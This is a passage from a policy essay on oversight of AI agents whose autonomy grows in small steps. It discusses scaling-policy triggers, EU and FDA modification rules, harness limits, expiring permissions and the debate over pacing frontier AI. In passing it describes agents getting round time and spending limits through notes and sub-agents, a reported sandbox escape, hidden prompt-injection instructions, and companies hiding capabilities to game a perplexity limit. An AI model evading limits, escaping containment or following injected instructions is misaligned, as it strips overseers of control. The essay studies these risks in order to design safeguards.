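The 2024 version of the policy had a trigger much like the doubling rule. Anthropic had to reassess its models after a fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The document that accompanies a new model can count as such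 an analysis, so the point of comparison may rise with every release, and a series of modest improvements might never trigger the separate analysis.

The regular report is the better safeguard against small steps, because it is required no matter how small they were. But models can improve a lot in the six months between reports. If the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's measurements suggest, it grows about 3.2-fold in that time.

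Most of Anthropic's thresholds concern a model's capabilities rather than its permissions. One exception covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. A company could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access. The policy doesn't quantify "extensive", so somebody has to notice when many small grants of access add up to it.

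### Modification rules and change plans

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change not planned for in the first assessment that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. This definition refers back to the first assessment rather than the previous version, so providers should arguably consider the combined effect of small changes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, which for many uses were due to start in August 2026, until as late as December 2027.

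Many AI agents are outside the rule because they aren't high-risk systems. An agent that only schedules job interviews probably isn't high-risk, but an employer that lets it rank the applicants changes its purpose and can take on the provider's duties. With a general-purpose agent, an employee can make that change by typing a new instruction, which engineers and lawyers might never see.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies another developer's model normally becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Several smaller rounds of retraining, much like the 20% updates, could each stay below that threshold and escape the rule unless regulators added them together. Letting an agent run longer or giving it new tools requires no retraining, so the threshold wouldn't catch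 those changes.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical software in advance, under a power Congress gave it in 2022. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" that lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

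The FDA's guidance on these plans also asks manufacturers to describe the collective effect of all the planned changes. For ordinary changes, its 2017 guidance tells them to compare the device with the version the agency last cleared. The same approach would compare an agent with the version that last received a full review.

An agent's developer could agree on a similar plan with an outside reviewer. The plan might allow unattended runs of up to two hours, as long as the agent's rate of harmful actions in tests stayed below a set level. It might also exclude any power to make payments. In the opening example, the plan would cover the first seven updates but not the eighth.

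A plan like this would suit an agent with a narrow job, such as handling refunds for an online shop. A manufacturer can test tumour-detection software on scans with known diagnoses, but no comparable test covers everything that people might ask a general-purpose agent to do.

### Limits on what an agent may do before someone looks

The harness can stop an agent after a set time or amount of spending, or when it tries to use a file or account outside its task. These limits resemble the proposed limits on a weapon's area, duration and target types. They don't depend on whether the agent follows instructions, which is why Jarred Sumner used technical limits in the Bun rewrite.

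Requiring a person to approve irreversible actions looks especially worthwhile because it would add little work. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, so a person would have to approve about one in 125. However, these actions are hard to recognise. An agent's edit to a script is easy to undo, but if another program runs that script at midnight, the edit could delete customer records before anyone sees it.

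Agents can also get around a limit without breaking it. An agent that has to stop after two hours can leave notes so that a new run can continue its work. A limit of $100 per agent allows a team of 64 agents to spend $6,400. The harness should count the time and money spent on the whole task, including by any agents the first one starts. Someone could also raise the limit itself by 20% ten times, so companies need to apply the doubling rule to limits as well.

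Expiring permissions address settings that people choose once and then forget. Anthropic's 2024 security plans included giving staff temporary access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with the fewest permissions necessary. A company could limit its agents' permissions in the same way. Automatic approval might end after 90 days and whenever the company switches to a more capable model, because the user granted that approval to a weaker one.

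The user would probably approve a renewal request quickly if it came with no other information. The user could decide better after seeing the longest run since the last renewal, the number of agents involved and any irreversible actions those agents took.

Somebody also has to look at all the permissions together. Under Anthropic's policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts and handles reports of noncompliance. Staff can report a problem to someone else, which matters if the problem is the officer's own decision. If nobody has this job, people can leave a problem for others to handle, much as the agents in the sepsis experiment did.

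An owner needs the authority to refuse and enough time to investigate. One who also has to meet a target for the number of tasks agents complete has a reason to approve almost everything.

Incident reports can show that a limit was too loose, but usually after something has gone wrong. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Laws often require reports only for much more serious harm. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that results in injury or death. An agent deleting the wrong database would probably not qualify, and an agent that runs for three hours without trouble produces no incident to report.

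### The debate about pacing AI development

In late 2026 the largest AI companies also began to discuss limits on the models themselves. *Coordinated Pausing* had already proposed that developers pause when evaluations found dangerous capabilities, in versions ranging from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to pause.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman also think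 it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

They suggest measuring perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. If a model always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use "loss", the logarithm of perplexity, instead.

One advantage of a limit on perplexity is that it is fixed, so a company would reach it whether it improved its model in one large step or ten small ones. But Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a short commentary titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if the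 companies agree on a limit and on who will check compliance, but so far they have announced neither.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because loss misses much of what makes models capable, companies could game it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

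Loss can miss large differences in capability between models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Lorica also points out that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, which helps explain its appeal. In METR's November measurements, Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, which is a problem for any limit that depends on testing them.

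*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, gives a clear example of how a company could game a limit on perplexity. The company could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, and it would appear incapable.

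Auditors would spot that trick, but a company could use a subtler one. If the model with a perplexity of 4 assigned a probability of one in a billion to one in every hundred correct pieces of text, its perplexity would rise to about 4.9, but it might be just as useful for most tasks. Larsen and colleagues therefore think auditors may have to read the training code and data and try to bring out abilities that a company has hidden.

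They also worry that, under a limit, researchers would keep discovering better training methods that their company couldn't yet fully use. If the limit ended or the company broke it, the company could apply these methods together and catch up quickly. Someone could also steal the methods. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit if a reasonable third party adjudicates it, because even a temporary delay gains time and the companies could improve the standard later. They would prefer a limit that also restricted progress in pretraining algorithms.

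Anthropic proposed a different set of measures on the same day as Altman and Brockman. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better versions of themselves without people.

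The company also took some steps alone. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). Its October roadmap promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

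None of these pacing measures directly limits what a user lets an agent do. A company could let the same model run unattended for six times as long without changing the model's perplexity. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closer by proposing to publish how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures describe Anthropic's own systems, but the measure of oversight could also help customers who run many agents.

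Outsiders would still need enough evidence to check such figures, and that can be hard to get. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access and could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic, reasonably wanting to avoid helping its competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

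### How far the comparison with weapons goes

Competition puts similar pressure on armies and AI companies. Ukraine and Russia each had reason to copy the other's drones, and Altman and Brockman want shared rules partly so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Adding autonomy is also cheap, since a guidance module costs about $70 and a user can turn on automatic approval for free.

In both fields, a system can gain autonomy gradually without meeting the definitions that trigger stricter oversight. The Switchblade is not subject to the Pentagon's senior review. Similarly, a coding agent can be allowed to run longer and use more tools while remaining outside the EU's high-risk category and below Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

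Many AI developers run their agents on their own servers, so they can see how long the agents work, stop them, and withdraw a bad update from every customer within hours. An arms manufacturer such as STM can't do that with a Kargu-2 it has exported. Developers lose this control when they publish a model's weights, because anyone with suitable computers can then run the model privately. Withdrawing an update also doesn't restore a database that an agent has already deleted.

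Unlike a diving drone, a coding agent can usually wait for an answer from its user, and no enemy jams the link between them. Most tasks can survive even an overnight wait. People who let agents work without approval are therefore mostly saving time, which is a weaker reason for giving up control than Ukrainian pilots had. Agents do have adversaries, who hide instructions in web pages or files that an agent will read. These attacks are a reason to keep a person available, since the agent may not realise that it is following an attacker's instructions.

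The comparison is weakest when it comes to listing functions. A reviewer can check the steps of a loitering munition's attack one by one, but a general-purpose agent has no fixed list of steps to check. An agent with permission to run commands can do almost anything the computer allows, and a better model can do more with the same permission. For example, it may work out how to send email from the command line even though nobody gave it an email tool.

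For this reason, a rule modelled on the Pentagon's senior review, which depends on whether a weapon gains a particular function, would work poorly for agents. Reviewers would learn more by listing what the agent can access, such as bank accounts, customer records and the company's live website, and checking whether that list has grown since the last review.

### The cost of too much review

Reviewing every update would be slow. If each review took 14 days, the length of Anthropic's new waiting period, the ten updates in the opening example would spend 20 weeks in review, compared with four weeks under the doubling rule. Some of the delayed updates would make the agent safer, for instance by fixing a fault that lets it delete other people's work.

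Users would also lose whatever the agent could have done during a review. Amodei makes a broader version of this argument against stopping AI development altogether, because doing so would forgo benefits in medicine and science and authoritarian states could build powerful AI first. These are reasons to keep reviews short and reserve them for important changes, but not to skip one when an agent's freedom has doubled.

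Reviewing more often can also make each review worse. Anthropic originally tested its models every three months and found that this forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods. One round still finished three days late. The company then lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic had an interest in fewer deadlines, but users who must approve every action an agent takes face a similar problem.

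Developers could save time by requiring a review before release only for changes that are hard to undo. They could let an agent run slightly longer without a review, watch the results and reverse the change if necessary. Access to payments or customer records would need a review first, because the agent might do lasting damage before anyone could respond.

A company can also check whether its reviewers are still paying attention by occasionally submitting an update with a known fault and seeing whether they approve it. For example, the update could set a spending limit for an agent that doesn't count what is spent by other agents it starts.
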